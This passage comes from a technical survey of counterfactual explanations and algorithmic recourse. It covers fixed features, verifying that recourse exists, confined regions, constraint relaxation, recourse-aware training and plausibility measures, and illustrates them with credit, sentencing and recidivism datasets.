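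Reachable sets grow exponentially with the number of free features, so the method first splits the features into groups that no rule connects. It then lists the possible values of each group separately and combines them. On the coarse loan grid, where no features are linked, this means listing 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19 values to describe 500 points. A fixed feature contributes one value. Two linked features must stay in one group, and the program has to list their joint values.

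A lender can build the lists once, test many candidate models on them, and reuse the work for people who differ only in immutable features. The lender also saves time by starting with a partial list for everyone and completing it only for those whose partial list contains no approval.

Sometimes the model's error rate is enough to prove, without any queries, that an applicant has a counterfactual. Suppose a dataset contains 100 people who repaid their loans, and eight of them are in the applicant's reachable set. A model that wrongly refuses five of the 100 must approve at least three of those eight, so the applicant has a counterfactual. In general, a counterfactual must exist if the share of repayers the model refuses is smaller than the share in the reachable set. Fixing more features shrinks the reachable set and makes this condition harder to meet.

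### Fixed predictions in credit data

In 2023 experiments, Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three credit datasets: HELOC (5,842 people), German credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). They divided continuous features into bands and imposed only rules that hold for everyone, such as not changing protected attributes and keeping related columns consistent. They then compared the complete lists with the answers from DiCE and, for the linear models, from the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. All results are percentages of the people the model refused.

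| Data | Model | No counterfactual exists | Loopholes, integer program | Loopholes, DiCE | Blindspots, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
| HELOC | boosted trees | 22.3 | – | 42.1 | 21.1 |
| HELOC | random forest | 31.3 | – | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| German | logistic regression | 7.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| German | boosted trees | 7.1 | – | 23.1 | 0.0 |
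| German | random forest | 28.6 | – | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | logistic regression | 15.6 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | boosted trees | 16.5 | – | 34.7 | 5.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | random forest | 0.2 | – | 57.7 | 2.3 |

On HELOC, DiCE found no counterfactual for 42.7% of the people refused by the boosted trees. A counterfactual did exist for about half of them, so the error message was almost useless for telling whether there was one.

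The integer program's results show that a method can correctly detect whether an allowed change exists and still return one that breaks a rule. On Give Me Some Credit, it returned a change for 84.4% of refused people, exactly the share who had an allowed one. Yet 40.7% got a change that broke a rule, although an allowed change existed for all of them. The program can enforce limits on single features, but in this comparison it did not have the rules that link features.

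The percentages in the third column are minimums because every rule in the experiment applied to all applicants. If an applicant also refuses to move house or change jobs, their reachable set is smaller, so the share of applicants without a counterfactual can rise but not fall. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

They also suggest using the results to choose between models. On HELOC, the boosted trees and the forest separated good from bad borrowers about equally well, but the share of refused applicants without a counterfactual was 9 percentage points higher for the forest. The choice has to be made separately for each dataset, because on Give Me Some Credit the forest left almost no refused applicants without a counterfactual, though it was also the least accurate of the three models.

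### Fixed features, one-way rules and linked rules

A further test on HELOC added the rules in stages, using the linear model:

| Rules enforced | Refused people with a counterfactual |
|---|---|
| fixed features and permitted values | 99.9% |
| the same, plus one-way rules | 85.9% |
| the same, plus linked rules | 77.8% |

Fixing immutable features alone left almost everyone with a counterfactual. One-way rules lowered the share of people with one by 14 percentage points, and linked rules lowered it by another 8. The main text of *Prediction without Preclusion* gives the share as about 99% for a search that already enforces one-way rules, but in the detailed results that figure applies before those rules are added. The sizes of the last two drops also depend on the order of the rules, since a rule added later can only affect people who still have a counterfactual.

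The 99.9% was largely misleading, because 95.5% of all refused people received a change that broke one of the rules the search had not yet been given. A program that accepts only a mask can therefore keep every fixed feature unchanged and still advise nearly everyone to do something impossible. The mask may also seem harmless to a user who fixes features one at a time, until the program applies the other rules.

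### Continuous features

A reachable set has to be listed in full, which is impossible when income can take any value. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, instead draw random points from the permitted region and estimate the share that the model would approve. In the loan example, that share is 95% with nothing fixed, 67% with debt fixed, 21% with debt and the loan fixed, and zero with years in the job fixed as well.

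If none of n random points gets approved, the result supports a statistical claim. One can say with 95% confidence that the approved share is below τ, provided

n > log(0.05) / log(1 − τ)

This takes 29 points for a τ of 10% and 299 for a τ of 1%. On the German credit data, where the true shares could be computed, 30 points per person were enough to detect 88% of the unresponsive predictions, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

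Random sampling can miss a valid counterfactual when few of the permitted changes are valid. If the loan applicant keeps debt, the loan and years in the job fixed, and the income limit rises from 60 to 62, exactly one permitted income gets approved. Random draws would practically never hit it, while an exact solver finds it at once. Sampling is therefore best kept for models and rules that a solver can't handle.

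Unlike the lowest cost, the approved share can move either way when the constraints change. Fixing a feature raises it if most of the permitted changes to that feature would have hurt the applicant. The reverse happened in a test on detecting automated Twitter accounts, when Cheon and colleagues replaced the exact permitted region with a larger, simpler one that contained it. For one model, the measured share of accounts that could evade detection was then zero, compared with 57.1% under the exact rules, because the extra points had reduced the proportion of successful ones to below the 5% threshold.

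The same method can identify which constraint is responsible for a fixed prediction. Cheon and colleagues trained models on records of 29,400 people released from prison in New York State to predict who would be arrested again within three years. They fixed age and other personal details but let the number of earlier arrests fall to zero. Since nobody can erase past arrests, this was a test of the model, not advice. For 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, even a clean record would have made practically no difference. When the researchers lifted one constraint at a time, freeing age at release or the record of drug abuse increased the share of favorable predictions most, suggesting that these features had determined the predictions.

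### Confined regions

Testing one person at a time gives no information about future applicants. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) look for areas of the feature space in which everybody has a fixed prediction. They call such an area confined, and call an area responsive if everybody in it has a counterfactual, though many areas are neither.

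The ReVer program searches for confined boxes, which are areas with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. In the loan example, suppose that all applicants fix debt, the loan and years in the job, and that nobody can earn more than 60. Then everyone who owes at least 20, requests at least 30 and has been in the job for two years or less is in a confined box. A lender can read and question such a rule much more easily than a list of individual refusals.

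The proof rests on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. It holds that a set of them has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, gives a contradiction. With the three features fixed, the loan applicant's score is 0.5 · income − 31, so approval requires

−0.5 · income ≤ −31 and income ≤ 60

Adding half of the right-hand inequality to the other gives 0 ≤ −1, so no income satisfies both. The weights 1 and 0.5 are a complete proof of this, and checking it takes only simple arithmetic.

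ReVer searches for the limits of the box and the weights of the proof together, making the box as large as possible. Features with whole-number values would normally require a separate proof for every combination of values. Lawless and colleagues show that a single proof is enough under many common rules, including immutability, one-way changes and groups of columns in which only one may be "yes".

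They divided each dataset into groups with the same immutable characteristics and compared ReVer with an audit that checks only the people in the training data:

| Data | Groups | Responsive | Confined | Wrongly called responsive by the data audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 155 | 54.2% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Twitter accounts | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

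The data audit missed so many problems on HELOC because a group can include possible applicants with no recourse even if the dataset contains none of them. ReVer took under five seconds on average.

ReVer needs no personal data, only the model and a description of the population. Lawless and colleagues used it to examine a risk score from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which adds up points for 37 features. They fixed age and gender and let all criminal history features vary. ReVer found two groups that can never be rated low-risk. According to Cheon and colleagues, the score predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record, and outside audits of this simple, public formula had not caught the problem.

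ReVer handles only linear models, and boxes can be a clumsy way to describe confined regions. The researchers generated 100 confined boxes on each of the three datasets without finding them all.

### When no counterfactual exists

A person whose prediction cannot change under the constraints should get the proof of this, if there is one, and then learn which constraint would have to be relaxed. Researchers in constraint programming have studied this question for much longer than those in machine learning, because people who configure a product or draw up a timetable often set requirements that cannot all be met. Dev Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022) apply methods from constraint programming to counterfactual explanations in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*.

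Background constraints must hold, while the user's own constraints can be dropped. A conflict is a set of user constraints that cannot all hold together with the background, and it is minimal if removing any one of them resolves it. A maximal relaxation is a set of user constraints that can all hold together with the background, but would no longer do so if any dropped constraint were added back.

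In the loan example, the fixed debt, the fixed loan, the fixed years in the job and the income limit of 60 form a minimal conflict. Giving up any one of the four resolves the conflict. A relaxation can be maximal even if another one requires the user to give up fewer constraints. Suppose the applicant has fixed all four features. Freeing debt alone would solve the problem. Freeing income and the loan together would also solve it, and this relaxation is maximal because neither feature can be fixed again without losing the solution.

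Weakening a constraint often disturbs the user's wishes less than dropping it. These are the smallest changes that get the applicant approved when only income was free:

| Constraint to weaken | Smallest change | Counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| income limit of 60 | raise it to 62 | income 62 | 1.10 |
| fixed debt | allow a repayment of $1,000 | income 60, debt 19 | 1.05 |
| fixed loan | allow $2,000 less | income 60, loan 28 | 1.10 |
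| fixed years in job | allow half a year more | income 60, years 2.5 | 1.17 |

The smallest breach of a constraint does not give the nearest counterfactual. Repaying $1,000 stays closest to the applicant's wish to leave debt unchanged, but it works only if the applicant also earns $20,000 more. Repaying $11,000 departs much further from that wish but requires no other change, and the distance of this counterfactual is 0.55. Only the applicant can judge which is better, so the program should show both.

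The algorithm of Dev Gupta and colleagues starts with all the user's constraints switched off. It goes through them in order, tightening each one step by step until the constraint is as strict as the user asked or no solution remains. If no solution remains, the algorithm undoes the last step and moves on to the next constraint.

In one example, a shopper wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, 512 MB of memory and ten hours of battery life. The only match costs $2,616.99, so the shopper asks for one under $2,000. The algorithm keeps the brand, screen and memory, and cuts the battery requirement to 2.2 hours. Another Lenovo under $2,000 has a 14-inch screen and lasts 4.5 hours, and the researchers concede that it might count as closer to the original choice.

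The order of the constraints determines which of these two laptops the algorithm proposes. Battery life came last, so the algorithm relaxed only that constraint. If it had come first, the algorithm would have settled on 4.5 hours and then reduced the screen size to 14 inches. A loan program could use this by asking applicants to rank their constraints, starting with the ones they least want to give up. Immutable features belong in the background, where the algorithm can never propose to relax them.

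### Training the model to respond to free features

The remaining option is to change the model, and a small shift of weight may be enough. If the loan model's weight on income rose from 0.5 to 0.55 and the lender raised the threshold by 2 points, the applicant would still be 11 points short, but an income of 60 would now make up the shortfall exactly.

*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2021) proposes a way to train models so that people they refuse have recourse, meaning a permitted change that would get them approved. For each training case, the method estimates the permitted change that would help the person most and adds a penalty if the model would still refuse them after that change. The change to any fixed feature must be zero. A second step uses separate data to choose the approval threshold so that, with high probability, a stated share of people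 will have recourse.

On bail data, retraining the model raised the share of refused people for whom a gradient search found recourse from 32% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 64% to 63%. On a second criminal-justice dataset, recourse rose from 58% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. The retrained model for the second dataset gave the favourable prediction to 99% of the people who deserved it, but also to many more people who did not, so part of the gain in recourse came from the model being more lenient.

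Counterfactual training, the 2026 method of Altmeyer and colleagues, has a different aim. It tries to make the model depend on free features in the way that real approved cases do. During training, the program repeatedly generates counterfactuals x′ for some of the training cases, with the protected features masked, and pairs each with a real case x⁺ from the desired class. The model then minimises

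prediction error + λ₁ · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · adversarial error + λ₃ · size penalty

where s is the model's raw score for the desired class. The term in square brackets grows when the model prefers an artificial counterfactual to a real case. The adversarial error comes from half-finished counterfactuals, which have changed so little that the model should still give them their original class. The size penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit.

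Protection works through the term in square brackets. In a linear model, that term changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the gap between x⁺ and x′. Suppose x⁺ is the lender's customer A, who owes 10, and x′ keeps the loan applicant's debt of 20. This gap would make the model count debt more heavily. If debt is protected, the program sets customer A's debt to 20 for this comparison, so the gap is zero and only the free features gain influence. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, this lowers a linear model's relative sensitivity to a protected feature.

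They tested small neural networks on nine datasets, comparing the distance to valid counterfactuals under the same constraints after ordinary and after counterfactual training. The distance fell by 18.5% on average. On the four real tabular datasets, with age protected, the results were:

| Data | Change in distance | Validity after ordinary training | Validity after counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
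| US incomes | −4% (not significant) | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit-card defaults | +18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 100% | 97% |

Reduced sensitivity to age did not reliably reduce the change required for recourse, measured as the distance from the original input to the counterfactual. The distance rose on the credit-card data, where sensitivity to age had fallen to zero, and fell on Give Me Some Credit, where sensitivity had risen. Altmeyer and colleagues think the distance rises where small, unrealistic changes are no longer enough to alter the model's prediction.

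Validity across all nine datasets fell from 89% to 83% when features were protected. These figures come from gradient searches with a limited number of steps, so a failed search may have missed a counterfactual, or the allowed changes may be unable to alter the prediction. The researchers say longer searches would raise both figures. The distances cover only the successful searches. Where many searches failed, as on the income data, the hardest cases may have dropped out of the average, which would make recourse look easier than it is.

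The lender also has to choose the protected features before training. Protecting age helps every applicant who cannot change it, but doesn't specifically help one who later chooses to keep debt fixed. It could also harm some applicants, because a model that relies less on age must rely more on other features, and Altmeyer and colleagues warn that education or type of employment may be harder for disadvantaged groups to change.

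## How fixed features affect plausibility

A counterfactual can be valid and respect every fixed feature, yet describe a combination of features that few people have. If an applicant fixes their savings, the search covers only people with exactly those savings, who make up a small part of the data. The plausibility of a new income then depends on what those people earn. An income that is common in the whole population may be very rare among them.

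### Two correlated features

Suppose income and savings are standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. An applicant starts at the average of both, (0, 0), and the model approves anyone with an income of at least 2. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is once correlations are taken into account. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes its use in the cost of a counterfactual for credit approval. Its square is

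d² = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances. This applicant is at the average, so d² also shows how far x′ is from a typical record. With an income of a, savings of b and a correlation of r, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2r·a·b + b²) / (1 − r²)

If income rises to 2 and savings stay fixed at 0,

d² = (4 − 0 + 0) / 0.36 = 11.1

If savings may follow income, people with an income of 2 have savings of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and

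d² = (4 − 5.12 + 2.56) / 0.36 = 4

The second counterfactual is more typical of the data, even though it changes both features. If the data are normally distributed, 13.5% of people have a d² above its value of 4, but only 0.4% have one above the first counterfactual's 11.1.

Checking each feature separately would miss this. Savings of 0 are exactly average, and about one person in 44 has an income of 2 or more. Among people with average savings, however, it is about one in 2,300. The same d² can be written so that this comparison is visible:

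d² = b² + (a − r·b)² / (1 − r²)

The b² term measures how unusual the savings are, and the rest of d² measures how unusual the income is for somebody with those savings. Once savings are fixed, the search can change only the second part, so plausibility should be judged on that part. For an applicant with savings of 3, the most typical income is 2.4, but even that combination has a d² of 9. About 5% of all records have a d² above 6. A program that rejected every counterfactual above that threshold would reject every possible counterfactual for this applicant because of savings they already have.

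Both counterfactuals for the average applicant are valid, so a validity check cannot distinguish them. The unusual one is a correct explanation of the model, because the model does approve that input. It is weaker as advice, because few people have achieved that combination of income and savings. The training data also contains few such people, so the model's approval is mostly extrapolation.

### Fixing more features does not always make the answer odder

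As the previous section showed, fixing another feature can only remove valid counterfactuals. The most plausible of them can therefore become less plausible but never more so. The nearest one can go either way. In the loan example, one can compare each counterfactual with the most similar of the lender's three approved customers:

| Fixed | Nearest counterfactual | Most similar customer | Distance to that customer |
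|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | debt 9 | A | 0.63 |
| debt | income 60, loan 28 | C | 0.77 |
| debt and loan | income 60, years 2.5 | C | 0.50 |

Fixing the loan as well as debt forces the search to add half a year to the applicant's time in the job, which happens to bring the applicant closer to customer C. Three customers are far too few to judge plausibility, but the example shows why the number of fixed features is a poor guide to how plausible a counterfactual is.

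### Measures of plausibility, and where they fail

The crudest measure of plausibility is whether each value lies within the range seen in the data, a criterion that an income of 2 with savings of 0 easily meets. Better measures assess all the values in a record together.

Many plausibility measures use the distance to real cases. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) takes the average distance to the nearest few training records, while *CONFEX* (2025) uses the closest 10% of the records in the desired class. *GradCFA* (2026) lets users list the features to fix and also scores plausibility by the nearest observed records, but those records may have different values for the fixed features.

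Outlier scores compare densities instead of using raw distances. The most common is the local outlier factor (LOF), which is roughly

LOF(x′) = average density around the neighbours of x′ / density around x′

where the density is high if the nearest records are close. A score near 1 means that x′ is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score marks an outlier. *CONFEX* computes it with 20 neighbours, separately for each target class. Researchers apply LOF and isolation forests either to the full dataset or only to the target class, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025). For a refused applicant, the target class is the better comparison, since a profile can be common among all applicants and rare among approved ones. It also leaves fewer records to compare with.

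A density model estimates how probable each possible record is. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, scores plausibility as the logarithm of this probability under a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalizing flow. Another option is to use a second classifier. The Oracle Score in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the desired class.

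All of these measures become less reliable when few records share the fixed values. If there are again 100,000 accepted records and the features are independent, with ten equally common values each, fixing four features leaves about ten matching records. An LOF with 20 neighbours then has to include people who differ from the applicant on at least one fixed feature. Those differences add the same unavoidable distance to every candidate, so all candidates may look like outliers. Using only the ten matches avoids this, but an average over so few people is noisy.

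A density model returns a score even when no training record has the user's fixed values. The score then depends on patterns learned from other people's records, and the user can't tell this from the score alone. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same data can agree in a region that contains no training cases. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from sums and products, which can calculate the distribution given the fixed values exactly. The result still depends on other people's records when none match the fixed values.

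These weaknesses matter more when a program uses the score to choose which counterfactuals to show the user. *ACE* (2025) limits LOF and requires immutable features to stay the same. For an applicant with rare fixed values, such a limit may remove every valid counterfactual, and the program should then report the limit as the cause.

One safeguard is to score the original input in the same way. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* calls a counterfactual plausible if its density is at least that of the original input. When every fixed feature keeps its value, the density of the fixed values cancels out:

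p(x′) / p(x) = p(free features of x′ given the fixed ones) / p(free features of x given the fixed ones)

The comparison therefore doesn't penalise applicants for rare fixed values. Its drawback is that the standard varies from person to person. The average applicant in the example above already has the most probable combination, so any change would count as implausible. For a very unusual applicant, even a strange counterfactual could count as plausible.

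### When a free feature causes a fixed one

Correlation shows that a combination is rare, but not what would happen if the applicant tried to reach it. That depends on causes. A 2020 example in *Algorithmic Recourse* has a lender that approves a loan when

salary + 5 · bank balance ≥ 225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so they are $25,000 short. People in the example save 30% of their salary, so the balance follows the salary:

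balance = 0.3 · salary + everything else

Now suppose the applicant fixes the balance. This could mean that they will not act on it, perhaps because they have nothing to sell and nobody to borrow from. It could also mean that the balance will not change. The two readings lead to different advice:

| Meaning of "fixed" | Salary needed | Resulting balance |
|---|---|---|
| the applicant will not act on the balance | 85,000 | 28,000 |
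| the balance will not change | 100,000 | 25,000 |

On the first reading, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because the applicant saves $3,000 of it and each dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of income. On the second, the applicant needs a raise of $25,000 and also has to get rid of the $7,500 they would normally save from it. The usual distance adds nothing for this second action because the balance does not change. The result is also implausible, since people who earn $100,000 in the simulated data have average savings of $30,000, with a standard deviation of $2,500, and only about 2% of them have $25,000 or less.

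*Algorithmic Recourse* treats an action as an intervention, which sets one feature and lets the consequences follow. In a common type of causal model, where each feature is a function of its causes plus an individual remainder, the new value of feature i is

- x_i + δ_i if the person acts on it, where δ_i is the size of the change
- x_i + f_i(new values of its causes) − f_i(old values of its causes) if they don't

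Under a mask on actions, feature i follows the second line, while a mask on outcomes keeps its value at x_i. The two masks give feature i the same value only if nothing the person changes affects it.

The consequences can also work against the applicant. If a higher income requires a new job, as in the previous section, no second action can preserve the applicant's two years in the old one. The applicant then cannot reach a counterfactual that combines an income of 60 with two years in the job.

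A truly immutable feature needs a stricter rule. *Algorithmic Recourse* proposes that if a feature is immutable, its causes must be immutable too, because changing a cause could change the feature indirectly. This works for race and place of birth, but applied to the bank balance it would also rule out a higher salary, leaving the applicant no options. An interface should therefore include separate questions for "Can you change this yourself?" and "Must this stay the same?".

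In a second 2020 example, based on German credit data, the person could not choose the repayment period, which depended on the size of the loan. For a 32-year-old man, the search that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. Among 50 refused people, advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort than causal advice for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. The causal equations came from linear regressions on the same data, so the savings hold only if those equations are right.

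*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method* (Smith, 2023) checked DiCE against the exact causal models that had generated the data. Working out the consequences of each counterfactual in these models changed the class of ten out of 30. In several of the ten, DiCE had changed a grade that had no influence on the outcome in the causal model. The sample was small and calculated by hand, and one class change came from a score of 79.08 against a threshold of 79.07. The tests also left every feature free to change, so they show the general problem but don't measure what fixing features adds to it.

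Later work has built parts of this knowledge into the search. C-DiCE's rule that education takes time is a small handwritten causal model, while *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* uses a full causal model and applies its mask to actions.

### How much plausibility falls

The same 2026 study measured the effect of letting people act on fewer features. Its loan data came from a causal model with seven features, four of which people could normally act on. For each person, the researchers chose at random which of these four remained available. They compared a trained network, which favours plausible answers, with a grid search that accepts only plausible ones.

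| Features the person can act on | Network: valid | Network: plausible | Grid search: valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 22.0% |

With features fixed, the network still finds valid counterfactuals by moving into less populated regions, while the grid search returns fewer counterfactuals. For both methods, the share of people with a counterfactual that is both valid and plausible drops from roughly nine in ten to about one in four. The average size of the change in the grid search's valid counterfactuals rises only from 0.057 to 0.077, but that average excludes people for whom the search no longer finds one.

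The loss was smaller on real credit data from Give Me Some Credit. When the available features were random, plausibility fell from 95.6% to 88.6% and validity from 88.0% to 75.3%. In both experiments, features that the person could not act on could still change as a consequence of changes to others, so the figures don't measure how well a program would do if it held those features fixed.

Ranking features instead of ruling some out kept validity high, and the researchers describe the trade-offs as milder. The benefit is less clear for the plausibility of the network's counterfactuals. When the weights rose evenly from the easiest feature to the hardest, 53.2% of its counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 60.0% when a random number of features were ruled out. Weights that push changes onto one or two preferred features can apparently produce combinations as odd as those from ruling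 features out.

The loss may also differ between groups. In one simulation, each person could change only two of four features. One racial group was more likely to be able to change income and savings, and the other was more likely to be able to change the size and length of the loan. Race had no other effect in the data, but the advice still differed in cost and plausibility, and non-white women got the highest-cost and least plausible advice. These gaps would not appear in a test where everyone could change all four features.

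### RealAC: keeping the relationships between features

If the odd combinations come from breaking relationships in the data, a method can try to preserve those relationships. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, do this with a variational autoencoder that receives the original input, the desired class and the mask. During training, it minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the error in reaching the desired class
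- the change in the relationships between features
- changes to fixed features
- changes to free features
- a standard term that keeps the autoencoder's codes well spread

The relationship term uses mutual information, the measure with which UFCE chooses its pairs. For every pair of continuous features, the program calculates it once in a batch of original inputs and once in their counterfactuals:

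dependency loss = average over pairs (i, j) of |I(x′_i; x′_j) − I(x_i; x_j)|

The program divides each feature into 50 bins and doesn't require a causal model as input. At the end, it copies the original values of the fixed features into the result, so the mask is a hard constraint.

However, mutual information does not distinguish positive from negative correlation. For two jointly normal features with correlation r, it equals −½ · log(1 − r²), which is 0.51 for both 0.8 and −0.8. A batch in which people with higher incomes had lower savings could satisfy this term perfectly, and only the other terms would discourage it. Mutual information is also computed over the whole batch, so a few absurd counterfactuals among many sensible ones hardly affect it.

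To check individual results, Arefeen and colleagues predict one feature from another with a regression and score the gap:

dependency score = average of exp(−|predicted value − actual value| / standard deviation)

In the example with income and savings, an income of 2 predicts savings of 1.6. Savings fixed at 0 therefore score exp(−1.6), or 0.20, and savings of 1.6 score 1. The results for RealAC and DiCE were:

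| Data | Validity, RealAC / DiCE | Distance, RealAC / DiCE | Dependency score, RealAC / DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 99.6% / 99.6% | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.55 |
| Synthetic 2 | 100% / 100% | 0.11 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 98.7% / 95.0% | 2.64 / 2.31 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
| Grapevines (simulated) | 100% / 100% | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| US incomes | 98.1% / 99.4% | 1.61 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.56 |

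RealAC preserved relationships better on all five datasets, though only barely on the grapevine data. On the income data, its counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original as DiCE's, which Arefeen and colleagues attribute to more changes to categorical features. Once trained, it was about as fast as C-CHVAE and faster than the other methods. It requires a differentiable model and is not designed to limit the number of changes.

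The results also show that the range check is a weak test of plausibility. On the Synthetic 1 data, all of DiCE's counterfactuals counted as "plausible" because every value lay between the minimum and maximum in the training data, even though their dependency score was only 0.55.

The table contains less evidence about user-fixed features than it appears to. The published settings list two fixed features for the income data but none for diabetes or Synthetic 2. In a separate test on the 13 grapevine features, validity fell and distance rose as the researchers fixed more features, though performance stayed high with up to six fixed. They did not measure the dependency score in that test, so it is unclear whether the remaining counterfactuals became less plausible.

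Weighting relationships above about 500 also began to hurt the results on Synthetic 1. Some relationships are too exact for this method. Two features in the same data always add up to 100, so Arefeen and colleagues had to add a separate term for that rule. If a user fixes one of those features, the other has only one possible value, even if the mask marks it as free.

### Denial constraints: ruling out impossible combinations

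Exact relationships are easier to state as rules. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, such as a person under 17 with a doctorate. It can also compare two records, for example by requiring that no flat have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another but less floor space. Software can find such rules by looking for combinations that never occur in the data.

Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, combine these rules with fixed features in a loop:

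1. DiCE proposes several counterfactuals that keep the fixed features.
2. An SMT solver moves each one to the nearest record that satisfies every rule and still keeps the fixed features.
3. The program queries the model again. It keeps the records that still get the desired output and sends the others back to DiCE as new starting points.
4. When it has enough, it selects a set that is close to the original input and varied.

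Suppose the lender's data contain nobody who earns over 55 with less than three years in the job. With debt and the loan fixed, the nearest counterfactual, an income of 60 with 2.5 years, breaks this pattern. The smallest correction is to increase the time in the job to three years, which puts the record at a distance of 1.33 from the applicant. An income of 58 with three years would also fit the pattern and get approval, at a distance of 1.23. The loop can miss this closer option because the solver minimizes the distance to DiCE's proposal rather than to the applicant.

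Correcting a counterfactual to satisfy the constraints can also undo the change in prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a model values a Manhattan flat of 679 square feet, with one bedroom and one bathroom, below $1 million, and the location is fixed. DiCE proposes 1,750 square feet, but the data include smaller flats with more bedrooms and bathrooms, so the solver cuts the area to 704 square feet and the predicted value falls below $1 million again. A second round finds a flat of 1,568 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It satisfies every rule, but most buyers would find it unusual. Denial constraints exclude only the combinations that a rule forbids, so odd ones can still get through.

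Asael and colleagues compared the loop with plain DiCE on four datasets:

| Data | DiCE's counterfactuals that break a rule | Change in distance when the rules hold | Diversity, DiCE / with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 100% | up by less than 10% | 0.976 / 0.959 |
| New York housing | 97.1% | down by 36–45% | 0.979 / 0.913 |
| Tax | 100% | up by less than 10% | 0.886 / 0.881 |
| Census | 55.9% | up by about 31% | 0.989 / 0.989 |

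The distance fell on the housing data because DiCE had changed the inputs much more than necessary, and the corrections moved its proposals closer to the original inputs. Methods that model the data distribution were no better at following the rules. On the income data, every usable counterfactual from C-CHVAE and three other methods broke at least one rule, though each method produced at most ten usable counterfactuals.

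The loop is designed to produce counterfactuals that break no mined rules, so its violation rate of zero doesn't show that they are realistic. Some of the rules may reflect gaps in the data more than facts about the world. Counting how many new, real records break them would show how seriously to take DiCE's 100% violation rate. Asael and colleagues reply that an overly specific rule only narrows the choice of counterfactuals and never lets in a bad one. But if a user has already fixed several features, narrowing the choice further can leave no counterfactual.

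The main drawback is running time. The fastest version took 2.9 times as long as DiCE on the housing data, 6.9 times on the census data and 10.5 times on the income data. Rules that compare records are slow to apply because the solver has to check a candidate against every record. Fixed features reduce the number of checks: if the type of property is fixed as a flat, a rule about properties of the same type can ignore all the houses. On the census data, this reduced the number of conditions from 7.2 million to about 246,000. Generating the counterfactuals then took 334 seconds, compared with 18,871 for the simple version. When all the conditions were prepared in advance, which took 6,168 seconds and was done only once, each run took 301 seconds.

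Looking up the nearest real record with the same fixed values would avoid impossible combinations without a solver. In the part of the experiment that tested corrections alone, this lookup failed in 10–20% of cases when some features were fixed. On the three datasets with fixed features, the records it found were 63–197% further from the original input than the solver's results.

Some changes are impossible even when the records before and after are both plausible. For example, a widowed person cannot become someone who has never married. A denial constraint cannot exclude this change because it checks only the new record. Asael and colleagues handle such cases in the distance function, setting an infinite distance from "widowed" to "never married" and a large one from farming to a professional job. On the income data, this removed nearly all of the transitions penalized this way without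 increasing the average ordinary distance, but each correction took 1.13 seconds instead of 0.35.
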